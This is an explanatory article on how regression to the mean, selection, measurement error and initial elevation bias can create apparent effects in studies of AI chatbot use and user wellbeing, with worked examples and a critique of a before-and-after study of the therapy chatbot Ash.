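# Regression Artifacts in Studies of AI Use and User Wellbeing

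## How changes in wellbeing are measured

A regression artifact is an apparent effect that comes from how researchers select, measure or compare people, rather than from anything that happened to them. The name comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme score to score closer to the average the next time. Chatbot research is susceptible to these artifacts for two reasons. People who start using a chatbot, or use one heavily, often differ in loneliness or mood from people who do not. Scores on wellbeing questionnaires also change from one survey to the next even when nothing has affected the respondents.

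A company or research team usually has wellbeing scores for the same users at two times, perhaps a month apart, and some record of how much they used the product. If average loneliness has fallen by two points, the company would like to know whether its chatbot was responsible. The answer depends partly on the questionnaire and partly on how those users would have scored without the chatbot, which no questionnaire can record.

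### The questionnaires

Researchers most often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022) found it in 64% of the studies in a large database covering the eight standard loneliness questionnaires. Respondents rate how often each of 20 statements applies to them, such as "I lack companionship", and the researcher reverses the scores for positively worded items and adds up the answers. Shorter versions include two eight-item scales that do not contain the same eight items. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) cut the scale to three questions that an interviewer can ask over the telephone.

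Studies commonly measure depression with the PHQ-9 (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) and anxiety with the GAD-7, which was introduced in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006). On both, people rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks. Chatbot studies also measure other outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

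| Measure | How it is built | Possible scores | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | 20 items, 1 to 4 each, summed | 20–80 | lonelier |
| Eight-item version in Fang and colleagues | 8 items, on the scale of a single item | 1–4 | lonelier |
| Three-item version | 3 items, 1 to 3 each, summed | 3–9 | lonelier |
| PHQ-9 | 9 symptoms, 0 to 3 each, summed | 0–27 | more depressed (10 or more: at least moderate) |
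| GAD-7 | 7 symptoms, 0 to 3 each, summed | 0–21 | more anxious (10 or more: at least moderate) |
| Emotional dependence in Fang and colleagues | distress at separation, felt need for the chatbot | 1–5 | more dependent |
| Socialization in Fang and colleagues | contact with family and friends | 0–5 | more contact |

A one-point fall is trivial on the 20-item loneliness scale but large on the version that runs from 1 to 4. Scales also differ in how much room they leave for change. Older Americans in the survey by Hughes and colleagues averaged 3.89 on a scale whose lowest possible score is 3, so most of their scores could hardly have fallen.

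Change is also harder to measure on dependence scales, because nobody can depend on a chatbot before using it. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, when the average score was 1.45 out of 5. That score includes any effect of the first week, so changes measured from it leave that effect out.

### The effect of use and the change score

Call the first measurement of an outcome the baseline, Y0, and the later one the follow-up, Y1. The causal effect of AI use on a person is the difference between two follow-up scores: the one the person has after using the chatbot, and the one the same person would have had at the same moment without it. Only one of these ever comes about. The change score, Y1 − Y0, is a different quantity, since it compares the person with their own past. For someone who used the chatbot, the two are related like this:

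change score = causal effect + (follow-up without the chatbot − baseline)

A measured change in wellbeing combines the chatbot's effect with any change that would have happened anyway, due to things like a new job, the end of winter or a careless answer in the first survey. Take a user who scores 60 for loneliness at baseline and 56 a month later, a change of −4. If she would have scored 57 without the chatbot, its effect was −1, a small benefit. If she would have scored 53, its effect was +3, meaning the chatbot left her lonelier than she would otherwise have been, even though her score fell.

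In a trial where every participant used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that loneliness fell on average, but they note that holidays or the season could account for the fall.

Nobody can observe the same person's follow-up score both with and without AI use, so researchers estimate an average effect over a group. They also have to define "without", which may mean never having started for a newcomer but means stopping for an established user. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied stopping in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Starting and stopping need not have equal and opposite effects, so a result for one group does not necessarily apply to the other.

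### True levels and measurement error

The standard model for questionnaire scores splits each one into two parts:

observed score = true level + error

A person's true level is the average score they would get if they could answer the same questionnaire many times at the same moment, with no memory of having done so. It can include things other than loneliness. Maes and colleagues judged that two of the 20 UCLA items, including "I am an outgoing person", do not measure loneliness, but a person's steady answers to them still count toward their true level. Error is the rest of the score, and it can come from misreading an item or hesitating between "rarely" and "sometimes". The model assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated both to true levels and to errors at other times.

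Under that assumption, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of true levels plus the variance of errors. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true levels. Stability is the correlation between people's true levels at the two times, so it is a property of the people and not of the questionnaire. A researcher with two surveys cannot observe reliability or stability directly and sees only the test-retest correlation, r, between the two sets of observed scores.

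The link between them takes a few steps. Errors are unrelated to everything else, so the covariance of the two observed scores equals the covariance of the two true levels, which is the stability multiplied by the standard deviation of true levels at each time. To turn a covariance into a correlation, divide by the standard deviation of observed scores at each time. The ratio of the true to the observed standard deviation is the square root of the reliability, and it enters once for each survey. If the questionnaire is equally reliable both times, the two square roots multiply to give the reliability itself:

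r = reliability × stability

A single value of r therefore fits very different situations. Consider a loneliness score with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 at both times, where higher means lonelier, and with r = 0.7. Two sets of facts that would produce it are these:

| | Noisy scale, stable people | Good scale, changing people |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 0.78 |
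| Test-retest correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation of error in one score | 5.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard deviation of true change | 0 | 6.3 points |
| Standard deviation of change scores | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |

As the last row shows, loneliness scores typically move up or down by seven or eight points in both data sets. Nobody's loneliness has changed in the data from the noisy scale, but real change accounts for two thirds of the variance in change scores from the good scale. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with only two surveys.

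Published figures suggest that loneliness scales are reliable and that people's loneliness changes over time. Daniel Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports a one-year test-retest correlation of 0.73 and an internal consistency of 0.89 to 0.94. Internal consistency, usually Cronbach's alpha, measures how well the items agree with one another in one sitting, and researchers often use it to estimate reliability. Dividing 0.73 by roughly 0.92 to correct for measurement error gives a one-year stability of about 0.8. That fits the usual view, described by Hughes and colleagues, that each person's loneliness fluctuates with circumstances around a set point. Alpha tends to overestimate reliability, though, because a bad night's sleep that makes every answer more negative also raises the agreement among items, and so counts as true loneliness.

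Test-retest correlations over a few days are less affected by real change than those over longer periods. For the GAD-7, Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 within a week, compared with an alpha of 0.92. For the PHQ-9, Kroenke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 within 48 hours, but a mental health professional gave the second test by telephone, so the correlation also reflects any difference between written and spoken answers.

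Short scales are less reliable than long ones. In a Chicago sample of 229 people, Hughes and colleagues found an alpha of 0.91 for a 20-item UCLA loneliness scale and 0.72 for the three-item version. If the true stability of loneliness over a year is 0.8, the correlation (r) between scores a year apart would be only about 0.58 on the three-item scale. This is lower than the 20-item scale would give, even if people's lives had changed by the same amount.

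A third survey can separate reliability from stability. Suppose the true level moves in independent steps, so that stability from the first survey to the third is the product of the stabilities over the two intervals. Reliability then equals the correlation between surveys one and two times the correlation between two and three, divided by the correlation between one and three, because the stabilities cancel. In the running example, the correlation between the first and third surveys would still be 0.70 for the noisy scale but about 0.54 for the good scale. The formula therefore gives the correct reliabilities, 0.70 and 0.90.

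In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, Mund and colleagues applied this method to single questions about loneliness, which 411 people answered up to three times at two-week intervals. Their reliability estimates ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, which is good for a single question. *One Lone Item* reports a similar retest reliability of 0.74 for the statement "I often feel lonely". Earlier estimates from a different family of models were much lower, between about 0.46 and 0.60. This may be partly because a low mood that lasts a month can affect answers given two weeks apart but will have passed by a survey a year later. The reliability of single-item loneliness ratings is therefore less certain than the higher estimates suggest.

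Researchers sometimes confuse a measure's reliability with the stability of what it measures. In *The Effect of Loneliness on Cognitive Functioning Among Healthy Individuals*, an analysis of a Canadian cohort, participants reported their loneliness over the past week and did so again three years later. Agreement beyond chance was low (a kappa of 0.34), and more than half of those who were often lonely at baseline were not at follow-up. The researchers noted the long gap but still called the result low reliability. However, many participants could have stopped being lonely in three years, and even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would then show low agreement.

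The running example's r of 0.7 is realistic for measurements a year apart, but probably low for a good scale over a month. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, final loneliness was 0.88 units higher for each additional unit of initial loneliness, which implies a correlation of about 0.88 if the spread of scores stayed the same.

### Effect sizes

Because wellbeing scales have different ranges, researchers often report a standardised effect size, which is a difference in points divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. An effect size is hard to interpret without knowing which standard deviation was used.

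Kroenke and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of their entire sample. Zhao and colleagues report that two weeks without AI assistants lowered loneliness by 0.10 baseline standard deviations relative to the control arm, which would be one point in the running example.

Other choices can make the same result look larger. A two-point fall in the running example is 0.20 baseline standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation of change scores, 7.7, gives 0.26. This number grows as r rises, because change scores vary less when people's relative positions are more stable. Recruitment matters even more. If a study enrols only people who score above 60, and scores follow a normal distribution, the baseline standard deviation among participants is about 4.5 points and the two-point fall becomes 0.45. Results from a trial in lonely people and a survey of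 all users are therefore best compared after converting both back to points.

### Three kinds of study

Every study of how AI use affects wellbeing needs a substitute for the follow-up scores that users would have had without the exposure. A before-and-after study of a single group uses the group's own baseline. A comparison of self-selected groups uses people who chose to use the chatbot less or not at all. It allows for the groups' different starting points either by comparing change scores or by analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares follow-up scores while adjusting for baseline by regression. A randomised trial uses a control arm, which random assignment makes similar to the treated group.

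A single study can include experimental, before-and-after, and correlational results. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different conversation topics, so those comparisons are experimental. They also found that loneliness fell over the month, which is a before-and-after result. Their most worrying finding, that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, is correlational because participants chose how long to use it each day.

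## Why extreme scores move toward the average

Regression to the mean works in both directions, so people with high loneliness scores tend to score lower in the next survey, and people with low scores tend to score higher. Francis Galton found the same pattern in the nineteenth century when he related children's heights to the average height of their parents. He called it "regression", from a Latin root meaning "going back", as Bland and Altman recount in *Regression towards the mean* (1994). Parents and children had the same average height, 68.2 inches, but the children of unusually tall parents were, on average, closer to that height than their parents were.

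Extreme scores can move toward the average without anything acting on the people surveyed. People who score 70 for loneliness are usually both lonely in general and having a bad week. At the next survey, most of their general loneliness will remain, but the bad week will probably be over, so their scores will tend to fall.

### The formula

The best straight-line prediction of a follow-up score from a baseline score passes through the two averages. Its slope is the test-retest correlation, r, times the standard deviation of the follow-up scores, divided by the standard deviation of the baseline scores. If the mean and standard deviation are the same in both surveys, the slope is simply r:

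expected follow-up = mean + r × (baseline − mean)

In the running example, with a mean of 50 and r = 0.7, someone who scores 60 at baseline has an expected follow-up score of 57. Individual scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so roughly a third of the people who score 60 will score higher the next time.

When the two standard deviations differ, scores still regress toward the average in standard deviations, but not necessarily in points. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives Galton's case, in which the standard deviation is 2 inches for parents and 2.8 inches for children, and the correlation is 0.5, so the slope is 0.7. Parents who are 2 inches above average are one standard deviation above it, while their children are expected to be 1.4 inches above average, which is only half a standard deviation for children.

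### How far a selected group falls

Researchers usually recruit everyone above some cut-off and not people with one exact score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person above the cut-off is C standard deviations above the mean, where C is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people above it. The expected fall is then:

expected fall = standard deviation × (1 − r) × C

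Davis (1976) gave a formula of this kind for epidemiological and clinical studies. *Regression to the mean* (Barnett and colleagues, 2005) notes that the effect is more noticeable when there is more measurement error and when researchers follow up only people selected by a baseline value. In the formula, measurement error lowers r, and C accounts for selection.

Suppose that researchers recruit everyone who scores above 60 in the running example. C is 0.242 divided by 0.159, or 1.53, so the recruits average 65.3 at baseline. Seven tenths of their distance from the mean remains at follow-up, which gives an expected average of 60.7. Their loneliness has fallen by 4.6 points although nobody has done anything for them. Higher cut-offs and lower correlations both make the fall larger:

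| Cut-off | Share of people above it | Their average at baseline | Their own standard deviation | Expected fall, r = 0.9 | Expected fall, r = 0.7 | Expected fall, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 58.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 16% | 65.3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 70 | 2% | 73.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 11.9 |

Selection also inflates the standardised effect size, often called Cohen's d, because it narrows the spread of scores. The recruits' scores have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, compared with 10 in the population, so the fall of 4.6 points is about 1.0 standard deviations instead of 0.46.

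Recruits had to score above 60 at baseline but not at follow-up, so their standard deviation grows to about 7.8. A wider spread at follow-up can indicate that selection had narrowed the spread at baseline. Pooling the two standard deviations gives an effect size of 0.72.

*Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users*, an observational study of a mental health app, contains a real example. It includes 101 users who began with elevated distress and had scores at both baseline and one month. Their average score fell from 23.67 to 17.59, while the standard deviation rose from 5.11 to 6.81. The fall is 1.2 standard deviations using the baseline value and 0.9 using the one-month value.

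The cut-off itself probably explains little of that fall. About 79% of all users scored above it, so it excluded few people. If r was 0.5 and scores were roughly normal, the cut-off would account for only about one of the six points. Regression could explain more if Soluna's users tended to sign up when their distress was unusually high.

### Why a more reliable questionnaire removes only part of the fall

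A better questionnaire would not necessarily eliminate regression to the mean, because r is reliability multiplied by stability, and either can bring it below 1. *Ignoring regression to the mean leads to unsupported conclusion about obesity* likewise explains that, in studies without a control group, measurement error can cause regression, but regression also occurs without it.

The good scale in the running example has a reliability of 0.90 and a stability of 0.78. The recruits who score above 60 average 15.3 points above the mean. A tenth of that, 1.5 points, is error, because the group includes more people whose errors happened to raise their scores than people whose errors lowered them. The other 13.7 points are real. By follow-up, the recruits' true levels have moved 22% of the way back to the mean, which lowers their average by another 3.1 points.

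Two thirds of the fall is therefore a real reduction in loneliness that would have happened even without a chatbot. With a perfectly reliable questionnaire and the same cut-off, the expected fall would still be 3.3 points. If people's loneliness never changed and the fall came only from noise in the scale, a perfect questionnaire would remove it completely.

### How studies of AI users select extremes

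The most visible way that studies select extreme scores is by setting an eligibility cut-off. A trial of a therapy chatbot might accept only people who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, just as a blood pressure trial accepts only people with high readings. According to a post on the Cambridge Blog, researchers who set a diastolic threshold of, for example, 95 mmHg can expect to see a spontaneous improvement.

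Such improvements can mislead researchers into looking for a psychological cause. In trials of brief advice about alcohol, people in the control groups commonly report drinking less by the end, which suggested that merely asking about drinking reduces it. In *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014) looked at 967 people in a New Zealand cohort who answered an alcohol questionnaire twice, six months apart. The higher people's scores were at baseline, the more they tended to fall, as regression to the mean predicts. Some of the reduction in the trials' control groups may therefore have come from recruiting heavy drinkers.

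Selection can also happen without a cut-off, because people choose when to sign up. Someone may download a companion app in the week after a break-up. In research on job training, economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip. Smith's *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs* describes it as the regular finding that participants' average earnings decline just before they join a programme. If earnings would have recovered anyway, the recovery will look like an effect of the programme in a before-and-after comparison.

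The size of the equivalent dip for chatbot users is unknown, but a simple calculation shows that it could matter. Suppose that each person's loneliness fluctuates around their usual level with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and that people sign up only when they are lonelier than usual. On average, they will sign up when they are 4.4 points above their usual level. If their usual levels average 50, the group will score 54.4 at sign-up, which would not seem extreme, and will then drift back to 50. A more reliable questionnaire would not prevent this fall, because their extra loneliness at sign-up was real. Studies that follow new users from sign-up, such as the cohort study of people using the therapy chatbot Ash, are open to this problem.

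Adjusting for earlier scores may not remove the artifact either. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-programme Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, used data from a large social experiment to find out what participants in a training programme would have earned without it. They found that changes in labour force status, such as becoming unemployed, drove participation more than changes in earnings did. Methods that controlled only for earnings did not adequately capture how participants differed from other people. Similarly, two people may both score 60 for loneliness, one because of a recent break-up and the other after years alone, and their scores a month later are likely to differ whether or not they use a chatbot.

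Automated monitoring can select much more extreme groups than a trial does. Suppose a company runs a classifier that scores each user's messages for signs of distress every week, and flags anyone more than two standard deviations above the average. If the correlation from one week to the next is 0.5, flagged users' scores will fall by about 1.2 standard deviations on average by the following week without any help. Only about 18% of these users will be above the cut-off again. If the company showed every flagged user a helpline number and nobody called it, the company could still report that four fifths had recovered within a week.

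The fall is usually smaller if the company measures recovery with something other than the score that triggered the flag. Suppose it sends flagged users a distress questionnaire in the week they are flagged and again a week later. The expected fall, in standard deviations, is C times the difference between the classifier's correlation with the first questionnaire and its correlation with the second. If these correlations are 0.6 and 0.4, the expected fall is about half a standard deviation, which is less than 1.2 but still enough to make the helpline message look moderately effective.

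### When a harmless chatbot appears to cause harm

Researchers sometimes prefer participants who are doing well, for instance to avoid exposing vulnerable people to an untested companion chatbot. Regression then makes the product look harmful. In the running example, people who score below 40 average 34.7 at baseline and 39.3 at follow-up, so a chatbot with no effect appears to make them 4.6 points lonelier.

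Milder selection has a smaller effect, but it could still matter. A study that excludes only people who score above 60 keeps 84% of the population, and their average loneliness score rises by 0.9 points. This is about the size of the benefit that Zhao and colleagues found from two weeks without AI assistants.

The same thing happens when a company selects users by their most recent score, because the formula also applies backwards in time. Users who score above 60 at follow-up average 65.3 at that point and 60.7 at baseline. A company that looks up the histories of its loneliest current users should expect to find that they have become lonelier since joining, whatever effect its product has.

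In a study that enrolled everyone, the loneliest users would seem to benefit and the least lonely would seem to suffer. The economist Horace Secrist misread a similar pattern in company profits. Firms with exceptional profits tended to fall back and weak ones to improve, and, as Kelly and Price (2005) recount, Secrist concluded in *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933) that all companies were converging toward mediocrity. Harold Hotelling pointed out the error the same year. Firms that start at the extremes can move toward the average without the overall spread shrinking, because other firms move outward and take their places. In the running example, the standard deviation is 10 at both surveys.

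### Other reasons why distress scores fall

Several other processes can lower scores over the same weeks. Episodes of depression or grief often ease without treatment, a process called natural recovery. *Measurement Error, Regression to the Mean, and Group Differences* reproduces a table by Campbell and Kenny (1999) covering untreated control groups in 19 clinical trials. Depression fell in 14 of them, and across all 19 it fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. These figures do not isolate natural recovery, because measurement error also causes regression in trials that recruit depressed people.

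Natural recovery and regression to the mean overlap. In a large population, some people are recovering from a bad period while others are entering one. These changes make true levels less stable and so lower r. The formula therefore already includes recovery, and a researcher who adjusted for it separately would count it twice. The formula can fail when participants are all at a similar stage of the same kind of episode. If everyone in a study has recently lost a partner, their loneliness will change at the pace at which people adjust to bereavement, and a correlation from the general population is of little use for estimating that pace.

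Seasonal change affects people whether or not their scores are extreme. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI wellbeing tool, loneliness fell over a university semester in both the treatment and control groups. The researchers thought the shared decline was consistent with students becoming more socially integrated. Loneliness fell more steeply in the treatment group, and only that difference is evidence that the tool reduced loneliness.

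A placebo response occurs when people feel better, or report that they do, because they expect a treatment to help. Unlike the other processes, it does not occur in a control arm that receives nothing, so a comparison with such an arm includes the placebo response in the chatbot's estimated effect.

| Process | Whose scores change | Does the average of an unselected, untreated sample change? | Does an untreated control arm allow for it? |
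|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | people with extreme scores when selected | no | yes |
| Natural recovery | people in a bad episode | not if new episodes balance recoveries | yes |
| Seasonal change | potentially everyone | yes | yes |
| Placebo response | people who expect the treatment to help | no | no |
| Initial elevation | people new to the questionnaire | yes | yes, if it answers the same surveys |

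### Initial elevation

People may report more distress the first time they answer a questionnaire than they do later. Researchers had noticed for decades that symptoms seemed to decline over repeated surveys, but they could not tell whether the surveys or events in people's lives caused the decline. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, separated the two by randomly assigning people to start at different times, so that on any given day they could compare newcomers with people who had answered before.

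One of the four experiments followed law graduates around the time of a bar exam. A week after the exam, when most had presumably relaxed, those answering for the first time reported morning anxiety 0.84 standard deviations higher than those who had kept a diary for weeks, although there were only 23 newcomers. Typical effects were smaller, with medians of 0.26, 0.34 and 0.16 in the first three experiments. Effects were larger for negative feelings and physical symptoms than for positive feelings.

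The third experiment, which surveyed college students every two months, most resembles a chatbot study. First reports of distress over the past six weeks were 0.29 standard deviations higher. Students who rated a roommate's distress instead of their own also gave higher first ratings, by 0.13 standard deviations. Shrout and colleagues took the roommate result as evidence that first reports are too high and as evidence against the idea that answering questions about one's own distress relieves it.

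*Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 5,285 people from an online survey platform. It found initial elevation in two of three experiments, including on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire and on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. *No Initial Elevation on Personality Self-Reports in an Online Convenience Sample* (Anvari, Arslan and colleagues, 2024) reported a later experiment with 3,329 people and found no initial elevation for life satisfaction. Its participants had completed a median of 368 earlier studies on the platform, so few were new to such questions.

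| Outcome | Gap between surveys | First-time answers higher by (standard deviations) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress over the past six weeks | two months | 0.29 | Shrout and colleagues |
| Anxious mood now | one day | 0.33 | Anvari and colleagues, 2023 |
| Negative feelings now | one day | 0.26 | Anvari and colleagues, 2023 |
| GAD-7 | two weeks | 0.12 | Anvari and colleagues, 2023 |
| PHQ-8 | two weeks | 0.13 | Anvari and colleagues, 2023 |
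| Life satisfaction | two weeks | −0.01 | Anvari and colleagues, 2024 |

Studies that ask people about their feelings every day, or several times a day, have produced weaker evidence of initial elevation. Cerino and colleagues, in *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022), analysed seven such studies and found combined effects between −0.05 and 0.14, with no reliable effect for negative feelings. Anvari and colleagues object that this analysis compared people with themselves over time, so real changes in mood could have hidden the bias. More recent studies have had mixed results. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no initial elevation, while *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that both the average and the spread of answers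 differed between the first day and a week later. Stone, Schneider and colleagues, in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026), accept that the effect exists in some studies but acknowledge the competing evidence.

Only one of these studies bears directly on loneliness. Arslan, Reitz and colleagues, in *Routinely randomise the display and order of items*, analysed the diaries of 1,259 women who answered a random selection of questions each day from a set that included one about feeling lonely. First answers to a question differed from later ones by between −0.06 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 4. But many of those first answers came after several days of answering other questions. The women also rated themselves as "less than usual" or "more than usual", so the result may not apply to a standard loneliness scale.

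It is also unclear whether people need to be new to the survey or only to the question. The women in the diary study gave ordinary answers to new questions in a survey they already knew, which suggests that the survey has to be new. One of the 2023 experiments by Anvari and colleagues suggests that only the question has to be new. Half the participants had taken a survey without anxiety questions the day before. When both halves answered the anxiety questions for the first time, their scores were about the same, so familiarity with the survey had not lowered them.

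If people's first answers are elevated by 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations, a before-and-after study of a chatbot would show an apparent benefit of a little over one point in the running example, even if the participants were a random sample of users. Shrout and colleagues suggest dropping the first set of answers or letting people practice with the questionnaire before the measurements that count. The practice may need to use the same questions, so it is safer to have participants answer the study's loneliness or distress items once before the baseline survey.

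## What before-and-after studies without a control group can show

A study that follows only a chatbot's users cannot separate the chatbot's effect from regression to the mean, natural recovery and inflated answers on the first survey. To estimate the effect, readers have to assume how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. For the therapy chatbot Ash, different reasonable assumptions give very different estimates.

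### The Ash cohort

Slingshot AI built Ash for mental health support and trained it on material such as transcripts and clinical interviews. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied people who responded to advertisements on Meta and then used Ash as much or as little as they liked. Users had to live in the United States, score at least 10 on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 at entry, and complete at least one later survey. The researchers excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addictions or active suicidal thoughts. Of the 1,808 user records they reviewed, 305 met all the conditions.

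Users completed the baseline survey before meeting Ash. They answered again at two, four, six and ten weeks, and their average scores improved on every measure. Standard deviations are in brackets:

| Outcome | Baseline | Six weeks | Ten weeks | Effect size at six weeks | Effect size at ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 15.5 (4.94) | 10.8 (5.99) | 10.2 (6.10) | 0.80 | 0.93 |
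| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 13.1 (4.42) | 9.5 (5.50) | 9.4 (5.40) | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Loneliness (four UCLA items) | 11.97 (1.83) | 10.78 (2.19) | 10.68 (2.23) | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Most of these effects are moderate to large. Dividing the falls in depression by the baseline standard deviation would have given even larger effects of 0.95 and 1.07.

The original title states that Ash reduces depression, and the abstract calls its support effective. In January 2026 the researchers revised the paper under a more cautious title, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, and called it a "real-world pilot".

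### How much of the fall regression could explain

By the regression formula, the expected fall is (1 − r) times the distance between users' baseline average and the average their scores are moving toward (the target).

Over six weeks, r should be lower than the 0.84 that Kroenke and colleagues found within 48 hours, and 0.6 is a reasonable guess. The target matters even more:

| Target | Expected fall, r = 0.8 | Expected fall, r = 0.6 | Expected fall, r = 0.4 |
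|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |

Scores fell by 4.7 points at six weeks. With a correlation of 0.6 between baseline and six-week scores, regression would explain about a fifth of that fall if scores regress toward a mean of 13, and nearly nine tenths if the mean is 5.

A target of 13 would make sense if the advertisements attracted people who are usually quite depressed and the cut-off removed only those who happened to be feeling better when they signed up. If the scores of everyone who responded had averaged 13, with a standard deviation of 6, excluding scores below 10 would leave a group averaging about 16. The actual average of 15.5 is a little lower, as expected if some users qualified on anxiety alone.

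A regression target of 5, the score at which mild symptoms begin, would make sense if Ash's users were much like other adults but had signed up during an unusually bad period. They would then average 11.3 six weeks later without help, close to the 10.8 that Hull and colleagues observed.

The right target is unknown. About 24% of the users were also in psychotherapy and 36% took psychiatric medication, which suggests that many had long-standing problems and that the target should be higher. But people are more likely to respond to an advertisement for a mental health chatbot when they feel worse than usual, which suggests a lower one. Scores from the months before sign-up would help identify the target, but Slingshot had no contact with these people then.

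The spread of depression scores also widened, from 4.94 to 6.10. Selection on baseline scores alone would widen the spread, to about 5.6 at follow-up in the example with an average of 13 and a standard deviation of 6. But the spread would also widen if Ash helped some users much more than others, so the change does not favor either explanation.

The entry cut-off cannot easily explain why users became less lonely, since nobody had to be lonely to take part. Lonely people are more often depressed, so a cut-off for depression raises average loneliness a little at baseline. However, if depression at entry correlates 0.5 with loneliness at the time and 0.4 with loneliness six weeks later, the expected fall in the same example is only about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with an observed fall of about two thirds of a standard deviation. Ash may have caused some of the observed fall. Users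 may also have signed up when they were both lonelier and more depressed than usual, or their first answers may have been too high.

Requiring a follow-up survey could bias the results in a different way, because users chose whether to answer it after trying Ash. People who felt no better may have deleted the app. Hull and colleagues checked for this among the 305 users, 160 of whom completed the surveys. Neither baseline scores nor the last recorded scores predicted who stopped answering. That is reassuring about those 305 people, but the check could not include anyone who never answered a follow-up survey.

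A larger study of Ash has the same limitation. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) includes 1,284 people, all of whom completed both the baseline and four-week surveys. The baseline survey became available only at the end of a user's first session, so changes measured from it exclude any immediate effect of that session.

### Comparisons with published benchmarks

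Hull and colleagues acknowledge that, without randomisation, the improvement might reflect spontaneous remission or a placebo effect, but they do not mention regression to the mean. They respond by comparing their results with three published figures: an average symptom improvement of 16% in the control groups of psychotherapy trials (Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021), a digital placebo effect of 0.28 (Hosono and colleagues, 2025), and a spontaneous remission rate of 12.5% in depression (Mekonen and colleagues). Depression among Ash users fell by 30% at six weeks and 34% at ten. Because their results exceeded all three benchmarks, Hull and colleagues suggest that "AI-specific therapeutic effects may be operative".

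A benchmark is better than no comparison, and a large enough fall would be hard to explain without some effect of the chatbot. But the comparison is fair only if the benchmark measures the same thing in people selected in the same way, and these benchmarks do not clearly meet either condition.

Ash users had chosen when to respond to an advertisement, scored above a cut-off and returned for a second survey. People in studies of untreated depression may not have been looking for help when researchers first assessed them, so they may have had less temporary distress to recover from. Control groups in psychotherapy trials resemble Ash users more closely because their members had also sought treatment. But their improvement depends on how each trial recruited them and how long it lasted, and an average across many trials hides those differences.

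A remission rate also cannot be compared with a percentage fall in an average score, because it is the share of people who recover. The 16% figure may have the same problem, because it comes from a meta-analysis of response, remission and deterioration rates. The estimate of the digital placebo effect comes from studies of anxiety, not depression.

Hull and colleagues also describe their effect sizes, 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety, as somewhat larger than the 0.61 and 0.54 from a meta-analysis of psychotherapy. The psychotherapy figures are between-group effects, which measure how much better treated patients did than a control group. The Ash figures are within-group effects, which measure how much users changed from baseline and so include regression, recovery and seasonal change. Subtracting 0.28 for the placebo effect would reduce the depression figure to 0.65, but that figure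 would still include those three processes.

### Why heavier use seemed to help

Regression to the mean would lower scores regardless of how much people used Ash, so greater improvement among heavier users would seem to favor a real effect. Hull and colleagues report that engagement predicted outcomes.

In the full sample, the relationship between use and changes in symptoms was weak. For each additional day people used Ash in a two-week period, their depression score fell by a further 0.15 points. Minutes spent and words exchanged did not reliably predict changes in depression, and none of the three measures predicted changes in anxiety.

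Hull and colleagues found stronger results after using a statistical model to divide users into classes by how their depression, anxiety, social support and everyday activity changed over the study. The model classed 29 users as "rapid improving", 129 as "improving" and 147 as "non-responders". The researchers then tested whether the relationship between use and falling depression scores differed among these classes. This is circular, because changes in depression had already helped to determine each person's class.

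Suppose, for example, that a chatbot has no effect, and that everyone uses it on 8 days in the first fortnight and on 4 days in each of the next two. The improvers' scores fall by 5 points in the first fortnight and by 1 point in each of the others, while the non-responders' scores fall by 1 point every time. The difference between the classes is then 4 points when people use the chatbot on 8 days and zero when they use it on 4, which could be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

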